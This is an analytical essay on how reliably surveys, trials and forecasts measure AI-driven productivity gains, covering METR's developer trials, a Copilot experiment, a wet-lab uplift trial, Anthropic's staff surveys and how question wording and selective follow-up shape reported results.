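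METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, examined how much the missing tasks might have affected the estimate. TFD estimated that AI made developers 6% faster across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, so their forecasts were again somewhat informative about where AI helped. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases observed. This raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

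The follow-up therefore can't show whether the most enthusiastic users, some of whom report very large speedups, are right. The first trial gives reason to doubt them, but METR can't measure the gains of people who refuse to work without AI, and some may refuse because their gains are real.

METR has suggested shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. It could also assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back tasks that suit AI, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Surveys like METR's 2026 one avoid these problems, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

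### Programmers who guessed too low

An earlier trial suggests that people don't always overestimate AI, so an analyst can't be sure which way to adjust survey answers.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose which programmers could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer works. Programmers earned between $20 and $160, with faster finishers earning more. Those who completed the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, which is 55.8% less time, or a 2.26x speedup.

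Afterwards, the Copilot group estimated how much the tool had changed their productivity. The other group watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped them. Both groups estimated an average gain of 35%, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate.

The programmers' estimate of 35% is a speedup of 1.35x if they meant more output, or 1.54x if they meant less time. Both are well below the measured average of 2.26x. But the trial was small, with only 35 people in each group finishing both the task and the survey, and the interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%. A 21% saving is a speedup of only 1.27x, so the programmers may have been roughly right and the measured average too high.

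People who had just used Copilot for an hour gave the same average estimate as people who had only seen a video. Each programmer did the task once, so the Copilot users never learned how long they would have taken without it. They may have been repeating a general impression of what such tools can do.

The task also suited the tool because it was short, self-contained and similar to much existing code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain, and the largest field experiment found a gain about half as large. People who expected a modest speedup from coding tools in general would predict too small a gain for a task like this and too large a gain for METR's difficult projects. That could explain why the errors in the two trials went in opposite directions, but it is only a guess because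 the trials differed in so many other ways.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A biology trial tested whether outsiders do better when they predict how much AI will help other people. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference could easily be chance.

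The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2x |
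| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3x |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25x |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8x |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. If the overall forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of four.

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted more accurately how often novices would fail. They were no better at predicting how much AI would help. They expected it to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third. Choosing experts by how well they predict overall results may therefore not produce better forecasts of a speedup.

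The trial had only nine successes, so it is also weak evidence about that ratio. The ratio's interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all the forecasts in the table. AI users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled these tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly expected too many successes, but they may have been less wrong about AI's effect than the headline result suggests.

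Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found after short chatbot sessions. One likely reason is that laboratory failures are hard to miss. A participant whose cells die knows that the advice didn't work, or at least wasn't enough, but a programmer may not notice that a task took an extra 20 minutes.

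After learning the result, the forecasters went from expecting a great deal of AI to expecting very little. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11% for a repeat in 2030. Only another trial could show whether they overcorrected in response to one surprising result.

### Predicted, perceived and measured effects

The table puts the main results on one scale. The laboratory figures are ratios of success rates, and the others are productivity multipliers based on time. For Copilot, the "predicted" column gives the guess of the group that only watched the video.

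| Trial and respondents | Predicted | Perceived afterwards | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025: developers | 1.32x | 1.25x | 0.84x |
| METR, early 2025: economists | 1.64x | — | 0.84x |
| METR, early 2025: machine-learning experts | 1.61x | — | 0.84x |
| METR, late 2025: returning developers | — | — | 1.22x |
| METR, late 2025: new developers | — | — | 1.04x |
| Copilot, 2022: programmers | 1.35x or 1.54x | 1.35x or 1.54x | 2.26x |
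| Yu and colleagues: small tasks | 2.29x | — | 1.09x |
| Active Site, 2025: all forecasters | 2.25x | — | 0.79x |

These results don't give a consistent discount for survey answers. Dividing each estimate by the measured effect gives a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 for METR's developers, 2.1 for the small tasks, and nearly 2.9 for the laboratory forecasts. For the Copilot users the factor is 0.6 or 0.7, so their answers would have to go up. Dividing the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 by these factors gives anything from 1.4x to 6.7x.

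METR's early trial is the closest to the work of AI companies, but an analyst who used it alone would get an imprecise factor. The measured slowdown could have been between 2% and 39%, so the factor for the developers' later estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7.

There is also more than one way to apply the correction. The developers' later estimate of the time saved was 39 percentage points too high. A 4x speedup implies a 75% saving, and subtracting 39 points from that leaves 36%, or about 1.6x. Dividing 4x by 1.5 instead gives 2.7x. We can't tell from METR's trial which is right, because it measured people's error at only one level of real gain. Their error in judging a tool that slightly slows them down may be a poor guide to their error in judging one that does most of the work.

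Random error complicates this further, since a developer who estimates the same task twice may give two different answers.

Even a well-measured discount would come from people who had agreed to work without AI on some tasks. It will be wrong for those who refuse if they get more out of AI or are more mistaken about it. METR found these people the hardest to recruit for its follow-up.

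## Surveys in which technical staff report their own gains

Surveys can reach people who refuse to join a trial, because answering questions doesn't require them to give up AI. They also supply most of the published speedup figures from inside AI companies. METR lists five earlier surveys of engineers and researchers like those at the leading companies. Four are Anthropic's, and the fifth is the exit survey from METR's own early-2025 trial. The list includes none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it has no figures from a rival to compare with Anthropic's.

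### Anthropic's four surveys

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that they estimated their average productivity gain from Claude at 50% (1.5x) and recalled a gain of 20% (1.2x) a year earlier. They also estimated that the share of their daily work involving Claude had risen from 28% to 59%. Both figures more than doubled, as the company says, but a move from 1.2x to 1.5x means they thought they got only 25% more done than with the AI of a year before.

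Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from eight answers on how Claude affected their productivity: less done than before, no significant change, and six levels of gain. Five of those levels covered steps of 20 percentage points, such as "40-60% more done in the same time", and the sixth covered everything above 100%. Someone whose output had quadrupled therefore had to choose the same answer as someone whose output had slightly more than doubled. About 14% of respondents chose it, so the average depends on the value an analyst gives that answer. Counting it as 200% instead of 110% would add about 13 percentage points to the average.

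The answer options may also have influenced respondents who weren't sure. The middle options were gains of 20–40% and 40–60%, which a respondent could easily take for the normal answers.

Anthropic found that its records roughly supported the 50% gain. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, they merged 67% more pull requests per person per day. But an engineer who uses Claude to fix many small annoyances will merge more pull requests without doing proportionally more valuable work. Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did. If all of the extra work had been worthless, the gain would have been nearer 26% than 50%. Some of it was surely useful, as it included tests, documentation and additional experiments.

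Anthropic reported the other three surveys in its system cards, each covering one model. For the Claude Opus 4.5 survey in November 2025, it recruited 18 staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and taking notes before they estimated their gains. The median gain was 100% (2x) and the mean was 220% (3.2x). Nine of the 18 reported gains below 100%, so the other nine must have averaged at least 340% (4.4x).

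In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people for Opus 4.6, deliberately including infrastructure and maintenance staff. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (2.52x). Without the single 700% answer, the mean falls to 115% (2.15x).

METR describes the survey behind the 4x figure for Mythos Preview as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic reported a wide spread of answers.

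| Reported | Respondents | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 survey | 132 engineers and researchers | Eight boxes, the highest for anything over 100% | Mean 1.5x |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | Own estimate after two hours of testing | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 in a wider range of roles | Own estimate | Median 2x, mean 2.52x |
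| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | Gain compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4x |

### Why the results are not a clean trend

The headline figures rose from 1.5x to 4x in about eight months, but the sample, the question and the type of average also changed.

The first increase, from 1.5x to 2x, coincided with a switch from a broad sample to the company's heaviest users. When Anthropic widened the sample again for Opus 4.6, a newer model, the mean fell from 3.2x to 2.52x and the median stayed at 2x. The company called the new estimates more modest than those from earlier surveys of "superusers". A better model may have offset the effect of less enthusiastic users on the median, but with 16 and 18 respondents the two medians could also be equal by chance.

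In the last increase, the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 is an arithmetic mean, while the 4x for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean. An arithmetic mean is always higher than the geometric mean of the same answers unless they are all equal, so comparing two geometric means would show a larger gain in usefulness than the 59% suggested by dividing 4x by 2.52x.

The baseline may also have changed. For Mythos Preview, the comparison was explicitly with no AI. The Opus 4.6 system card describes the estimates only as gains from using the model, which respondents might have understood as gains over their previous tools.

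The August survey and the Mythos Preview poll are the most comparable pair, since each had about 130 respondents. The August survey's highest answer option held down its average, but not by enough to explain the difference between the two results. Even if everyone who chose that option had meant 4x, the average would have been only about 1.8x. Staff plainly felt a much larger gain by the time of the poll, though it is unknown how much of the increase came from the change in wording.

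First impressions of a new model may also be too favourable. In the first weeks that staff used Mythos Preview, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. It followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

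### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR surveyed 349 people from February to April 2026 and tried to separate the value of their work from the speed at which they did it. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed a company or team. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for coding for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

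The median answer to the one question about speed was 3x. For the three questions about value, which METR defined as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x. On the value question that covered three years, the median rose from 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

METR expected a larger gap between speed and value because it thought there would be many Cadillac tasks like the academic's website. Such tasks may be rarer than it thought. People may also find value so hard to judge that they start from their speed gain and adjust it down a little, which would make the two answers too similar.

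The recalled gain of 1.3x is close to what developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed at the time, which METR takes as a sign that the survey captures what people typically think. The match doesn't show that those beliefs were accurate, since the developers in that trial were actually slower with AI.

### Agreement between the answers

Two of METR's questions about value are nearly inverses of each other. Someone who says that equally valuable work would have taken her two months without AI should also say that, without AI, she would have delivered about half as much value last month. However, METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers.

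METR expected higher answers to the third question, about how many copies of the respondent her team would need, but they weren't clearly higher.

The same people answered all three questions in one sitting, so the range from 1.4x to 2x comes from the wording, not from differences between groups. A company that asked only one of these questions would not know how much its result depended on the wording. However, METR found broadly similar results when it used each respondent's preferred question.

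Some of the moderate agreement between the value questions may be deliberate, because respondents could guess that METR would compare their answers.

METR also gave each response points for signs of poor data. A response got at least three points if its answers on speed and value clearly disagreed about whether AI helped or hindered the respondent. It got one point if the hours assigned to different activities added up to at least 150% of the respondent's working time. METR removed the ten respondents (3% of the original 359) who had more than five points. Most of its main results didn't depend on where it set this cutoff.

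However, only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common fault was reporting an impossible division of working time. These respondents' multipliers could still be right, but people who lose track of how they spend a week are unlikely to know precisely how it would have gone without AI.

### Who chose to answer

METR found its respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, although METR's staff and contacts were much more likely to respond. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

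A low response rate can distort even a median. Suppose a surveyor emails 1,000 programmers, of whom 200 gain 3x from AI and 800 gain 1.3x. If 6% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, the response rate is 2%, with 12 answers of 3x and eight of 1.3x. The median answer is then 3x, even though everyone told the truth and the median for all 1,000 programmers is 1.3x.

The reported gains could also be too low if the heaviest AI users were too busy to reply. METR suspects that its respondents had thought more about the subject than most people, or had unusual views about AI, but neither would necessarily raise the gains they reported.

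In METR's data, people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups tended to report larger gains. They may actually gain more, or optimism about AI may lead people both to use it more and to rate its effects more highly.

Anthropic's August 2025 survey had a better response rate. Anthropic messaged 207 people across 20 teams, and 64 of them (31%) responded. The other 68 respondents answered general posts on Slack, where people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to volunteer.

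### The low answers from METR's own staff

METR's staff reported smaller value gains than any other group it examined. METR offers four possible explanations:

- Staff know about the earlier trial, in which developers overestimated AI's help, and have corrected their own answers towards the truth.
- They have taken that trial too seriously and corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work from other respondents.
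- They are less free to switch to tasks where AI would help most.

METR leans weakly towards the first, but calls this an intuition. Comparing METR's staff with respondents who have similar jobs could test the last two. Choosing between the first two would require measuring how much AI actually helps METR's staff.

If either of the first two explanations is right, reading about one trial can change the multiplier people report without any change in their work. An AI company could test this by showing the trial's results to a randomly chosen half of its staff before they answer a survey. The difference between the two halves would show how much the results changed people's answers, but not which half was more accurate.

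### Claims of 10x and offers of salary

Seven of METR's respondents answered at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR read their written answers and, where it could, looked at their work.

METR found public output from two of the seven and was confident that they had overstated their value gain, or at least that any enormously more valuable work wasn't visible from outside. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions of what AI agents could do didn't match its own impression. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output or greater speed than as ten times the value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

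METR warns that the reviewer's bias can easily influence this kind of review. The review also provides little information about the more typical answers that determine the median.

METR also sought indirect evidence by asking what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of her salary to keep access for one month. If pay were proportional to output, someone whose output doubled with AI should be willing to give up as much as 50%, because her output would halve without it. Giving up 29% would correspond to a gain of about 1.4x, at the bottom of METR's range.

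But pay doesn't follow output that closely, and employers get most of the benefit of their staff's extra work. METR calls the evidence weak for this and other reasons. It didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had a Claude model estimate them from employer and location. The offers also varied enormously, and some exceeded the person's whole estimated wage.

Respondents also didn't have to pay what they offered. METR suggests that a future survey could remove some people's access for a month, with a known probability, so that respondents would have a reason to answer carefully. It would also like to ask about other work tools, because the 29% would mean very little if people offered nearly as much for their calendar software.

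### What transcripts can check

Records of people's work with AI might seem a better source than their opinions. For its study of Claude Code transcripts, which put the time savings of seven staff at about 1.5x to 13x, METR needed two numbers for each person's day:

1. For the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. If she was directing several agents at once, each window still counted only once.
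2. For the time without AI, a language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. METR told it to leave out failed and abandoned work, along with time spent setting up agents.

Either number can be wrong. If an engineer types one request and spends half an hour reading the resulting code, the method may count only ten minutes, which would make the time saving look three times as large as it was. If she types one line and turns to something else, the method also counts ten minutes, which makes the saving look too small.

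The time a task would have taken without AI is an estimate, just as it is in a survey. METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 made by people, who had mostly judged their own transcripts. On average the two were within a factor of two to three of each other, and the model's were usually longer. The model tended to count work as successful if the user closed a session without complaining. It also estimated times for a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would finish sooner. Nobody did the 34 tasks without AI, so the human estimates could also be wrong.

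METR also asked several of the staff at the end of a day how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code. All of their answers were lower than the method's estimates for them, and most were below its 90% intervals. METR treats this as further evidence that the language model overestimates the time people would need without AI. That may well be right, but because METR is using self-reports to check the method, the method can't also serve as an independent check on them.

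The person with the largest saving directed an average of at least 2.3 agents at a time, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may explain some of the difference in savings. It could also have led that person to take on extra work of little value, which the method would count as time saved.

### Loyalty and publicity

Surveys within AI companies have a further problem, because respondents are judging their employer's product. The first item on Anthropic's August questionnaire was the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers weren't anonymous.

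Staff may also know that the company will publish the results. A large reported gain is good advertising, but it can count against a model in a safety assessment. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that two results would together help show that the model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job: a median reported gain below 3x, and fewer than half of participants thinking the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work. An employee who wanted the company to release the model therefore had a reason to give a low answer. An anonymous survey with the same wording would help show whether either pressure affects the answers.

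METR's survey recruited mainly outside the AI companies, so it allows a rough comparison. On one question, its respondents' median value gain for March 2026 was 2x, the same as the median for Opus 4.6 at Anthropic. The matching medians are no sign that loyalty raised the Opus 4.6 answers much, but the samples and questions were too different to rule it out.

Anthropic suggests that its staff might be right where the developers in METR's trial were wrong, because its staff say they keep for themselves the kinds of task on which AI did badly in that trial. This is a reasonable argument, but the developers in the trial could also choose when to use AI, and many misjudged it.

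### Whom to ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or people who study productivity within the company, how much more valuable employees' work has become. METR expects these respondents to be less biased and better informed because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI is worthwhile.

A manager can also compare several people's output with what the same team delivered before. She sees whether a project finished early, and she doesn't judge speed by how easy the work felt. But she may not know which tasks AI helped with, and may credit it with improvements that came from a new hire or a change of plan. If she approved the spending on AI, she also has a reason to think it was worthwhile. METR offers the recommendation as a promising idea that its survey did not test.

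Redwood Research wants surveys of employees who know exactly what each definition of productivity means and are interested in forecasting AI, even if the sample is biased as a result. Its author believes that well-informed Anthropic staff who have thought about it in detail would put the company's serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5x than 4x. This is an outsider's impression, but a short survey could test it.

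Such people would be less likely to confuse speed with value. But they are likely to have public or settled views about how fast AI is advancing, and may choose a multiplier that fits those views. Anthropic describes a similar dilemma about heavy users. Their work may be unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model can't say much about what it can do. The company would like to hear from a wider range of staff and weigh both concerns.

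A company could combine these proposals by putting the same carefully defined question to a random sample of staff, their managers and a few people who study the subject, and publishing the three results separately. If the managers' answers were much lower than their staff's, the company would know where to look for exaggeration. Redwood Research would prefer an outside organisation to run such surveys, partly so that companies' results could be compared.

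### The case for surveys

Companies now rely on surveys partly because their other tests are no longer informative. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests for showing that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on its survey of 16 people, whom it had also asked whether the model could replace such a researcher. Anthropic argues that studying a model's effect on the company's research could be cheaper, and eventually more accurate, than building a fixed set of tasks.

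Respondents can also explain what a model does badly, which a productivity multiplier can't convey. The staff who tested Opus 4.6 said it had trouble managing ambiguous, week-long tasks and revising its plans in response to new information. These comments help explain how people could report large gains without thinking the model could do their jobs.

The evidence that surveys exaggerate gains is also limited. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but METR notes that most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. AI agents improved greatly in between, so part of the difference may reflect better agents rather than exaggeration. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that compared survey and experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

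Trials can miss gains that surveys pick up. In METR's trial, developers worked on one task at a time, and METR now thinks this design may understate the benefit for people who run several agents at once. Answers to a survey question about a whole month's work include that benefit, along with any value respondents wrongly give to work that nobody needed.

A survey with a constant bias could still measure growth. Suppose a team reports a gain of 2x one year and 3x the next, and overstates it by a factor of 1.5 both times. The true gain has gone from 1.33x to 2x, the same 50% increase the team reported. This works only if the question, the respondents and their bias all stay the same. Anthropic's four published surveys didn't keep the same question or respondents, and METR has so far surveyed its respondents only once.

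## Whether the same experts give the same answer twice

Repeated surveys can show that AI's help is growing only if people would give the same answer again when nothing had changed. Suppose an engineer reports a 2x speedup in April and 3x in June. She may have learned something in between, perhaps because a new model finished work that the old one couldn't. The June questionnaire may have been worded differently, or she may have thought of different tasks that day. If new information caused the change, her June answer is the better one. If the wording caused it, the surveyor's choice of words partly determined the result. Random variation in which tasks she thinks of makes both answers less precise.

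### Estimating the same job twice

Professionals rarely estimate the same job twice without remembering their first answer, so researchers have to set up repeat estimates themselves. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to attend three half-day sessions about a month apart. In each session, the consultants estimated how many hours they would need for each of 20 programming jobs, which came from real requests by users of a web-based database system. Over the three sessions, 48 jobs came up once and six came up twice, so the seven consultants produced 42 pairs of estimates.

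Grimstad and Jørgensen measured the gap between a consultant's two estimates for the same job by dividing the larger by the smaller and subtracting one, so 10 hours followed by 15 counts as 50%. The average gap was 71% and the median was 50%. Two-thirds of the pairs differed by more than 25%. Every consultant had at least one pair in which the larger estimate was at least double the smaller. One consultant put a job at 80 hours and later at 30.

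The first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.7. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the estimates ranged from 1 to 80 hours, and anyone who could tell a small job from a large one would have produced a fairly high correlation.

The consultants' estimates don't seem to have changed because they learned something about the system between sessions. The second estimate was higher in 18 pairs, lower in 17 and the same in seven, whereas learning should have moved most of the estimates in the same direction.

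Consistent people weren't clearly more accurate. The consultant whose repeat estimates differed least, by a median of 11%, had been off by a median of 81% in an earlier experiment that compared estimates with actual work time. Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that someone who answered "10 hours" every time would be perfectly consistent. A company therefore can't identify its best judges of speedup by checking who gives the same answer twice.

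Only seven people took part, and the repeated jobs were small. But the gaps were larger for the bigger jobs, and the descriptions contained less irrelevant detail than usual, so real estimates may vary more. Adding up all six jobs reduced the typical gap only from 50% to 36%. It is unclear why people vary so much. Jørgensen argues in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* that the step from understanding a job to putting a number on it is particularly poorly understood, and that professionals seem unable to describe it.

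A speedup estimate can vary even more than a single time estimate because it compares two times. The consultants' figures imply a typical random error of about 0.6 doublings in a single estimate, or a factor of 1.5. If the errors in the times with and without AI were independent, their ratio would typically be off by about 0.86 doublings, or a factor of 1.8. An engineer with a true speedup of 2x could then easily report between 1.1x and 3.6x. This range is probably too wide, because her errors would partly cancel if she overestimated both times. Averaging would cut the random error to about 16% with 16 respondents and 5% with 130.

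### Anchoring

People who have just seen a number tend to answer too close to it, even if it is irrelevant to the question. When all respondents have seen the same number, averaging their answers can't remove this anchoring effect.

Grimstad and Jørgensen cite experiments in which information of little or no relevance strongly affected software estimates, even though the estimators knew and accepted that it was irrelevant. Some of this research was on the influence of customer expectations.

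Misleading information may affect estimates less outside the laboratory. As Aranda (2011) describes in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the effort for the same five projects. Companies randomly chosen to receive misleading information gave different estimates from the rest, but the effects were much smaller than in laboratory studies.

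Staff at an AI company see many possible anchors, such as the last survey's average or a colleague's claim of 10x. These could affect a speedup estimate more than a software estimate, since few people have a clear idea of their own multiplier. The company could measure the effect by mentioning a colleague's gain at the top of each questionnaire, using 1.3x for a randomly chosen half and 5x for the rest.

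### Two wordings for nearly the same event

Much of the evidence on wording comes from surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 of them about the future of the field (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their forecasts are now outdated because the survey predates the AI agents that engineers use today, but the differences between the dates they gave still show how far wording can move expert answers.

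Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The table shows the year by which the chance reaches 50% in each combined forecast, including those from two earlier surveys.

| Survey | Researchers | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
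| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), already showed a gap between experts' forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

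Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. Before answering the question about all occupations, people considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included instructions not to. The gap therefore needn't mean that researchers hold contradictory views, but quoting only one of the dates would give a very misleading picture of what they expected.

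A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with a settled view could answer either version from the same probability curve. But on the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who estimated dates and 34 years away for people who estimated probabilities.

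Grace and colleagues can't say which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their headline date of 2047 therefore combines 2040 and 2057. For a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a different result, a median of 19 years.

In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change in the question greatly changes the answers, even the average answer to one version is a poor guide. But wording doesn't always matter so much. Several versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad all had medians of 5% or 10%.

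Wording has affected answers to speedup surveys less than answers to the date questions, but the effects are still large. For instance, the medians for METR's three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

### Changes between surveys

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time, so researchers had good reason to change their minds.

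A change in method doesn't seem to explain the new dates. The two surveys used nearly identical questions. In 2023, even the respondents who supplied probabilities, and so gave later dates, put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away, compared with 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two had similar opinions to the rest.

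Still, the 13-year shift was smaller than the 17-year difference between the two versions of the question in 2023. If the surveyors had switched versions between surveys, they could have hidden or greatly exaggerated the shift. The increases in Anthropic's productivity surveys are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Answers can also be too stable. Between 2016 and 2022, the average date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by only one year, although language models improved greatly. Researchers may have expected this progress or paid it too little attention, and the nearly unchanged average is consistent with both.

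An average can also stay stable while individuals change their answers, and most surveys can't show this because they recruit new people each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 who could be matched, the 50% date for all tasks moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample of researchers gave 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 group.

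The fourteen-year revision is substantial, but with 49 people it could easily be chance. The fresh sample was also asked about a less demanding milestone, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, instead of every task. That should have led to an earlier date. Since it didn't, researchers may have become more cautious after 2016, which would fit the matched group's later date. Neither comparison is conclusive.

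AI Impacts, the research group that runs the larger surveys, carried out another in 2024. In October 2025, it promised in its *FAQ* to release the results soon, but by May 2026 it had not listed them on its blog, so the latest published wave was still the one from 2023.

### How five worrying answers became none

Changes in experts' answers matter most when a company uses those answers to decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic asked the 16 staff in its Opus 4.6 survey whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act). A model that could fully automate such a researcher's work would have crossed one of the company's safety thresholds.

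Eleven people thought this unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting very small productivity gains. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

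That count was wrong, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time. METR thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped this objection in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

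The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, the company would still have reported that nobody thought the threshold was met. The options also distort any measure of stability, because a shift from 52% to 48% counts as a changed answer while a drop from 45% to 1% doesn't.

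METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied higher risk. Even without any pressure, this can lower the count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all 16 people were undecided, and that on any given day each had a 30% chance of choosing one of the two worrying answers. About five would do so the first time. The final count would then depend on whom the company asked again:

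| People asked again | Worrying answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the five who gave worrying answers | 1 or 2 |
| Only the other 11 | About 8 |
| All 16 | About 5 |

Nobody has learned anything or changed their view in any of these cases. The chance that none of the five would repeat their first answer is about one in six.

Anthropic had better reasons than this to discount the five answers. People who misread a threshold should correct their answers, and it makes sense to contact respondents who contradict themselves. But the other 11 respondents may have misread the threshold too. Anthropic could have checked whether any of them had called replacement unlikely while describing a model that seemed capable of it.

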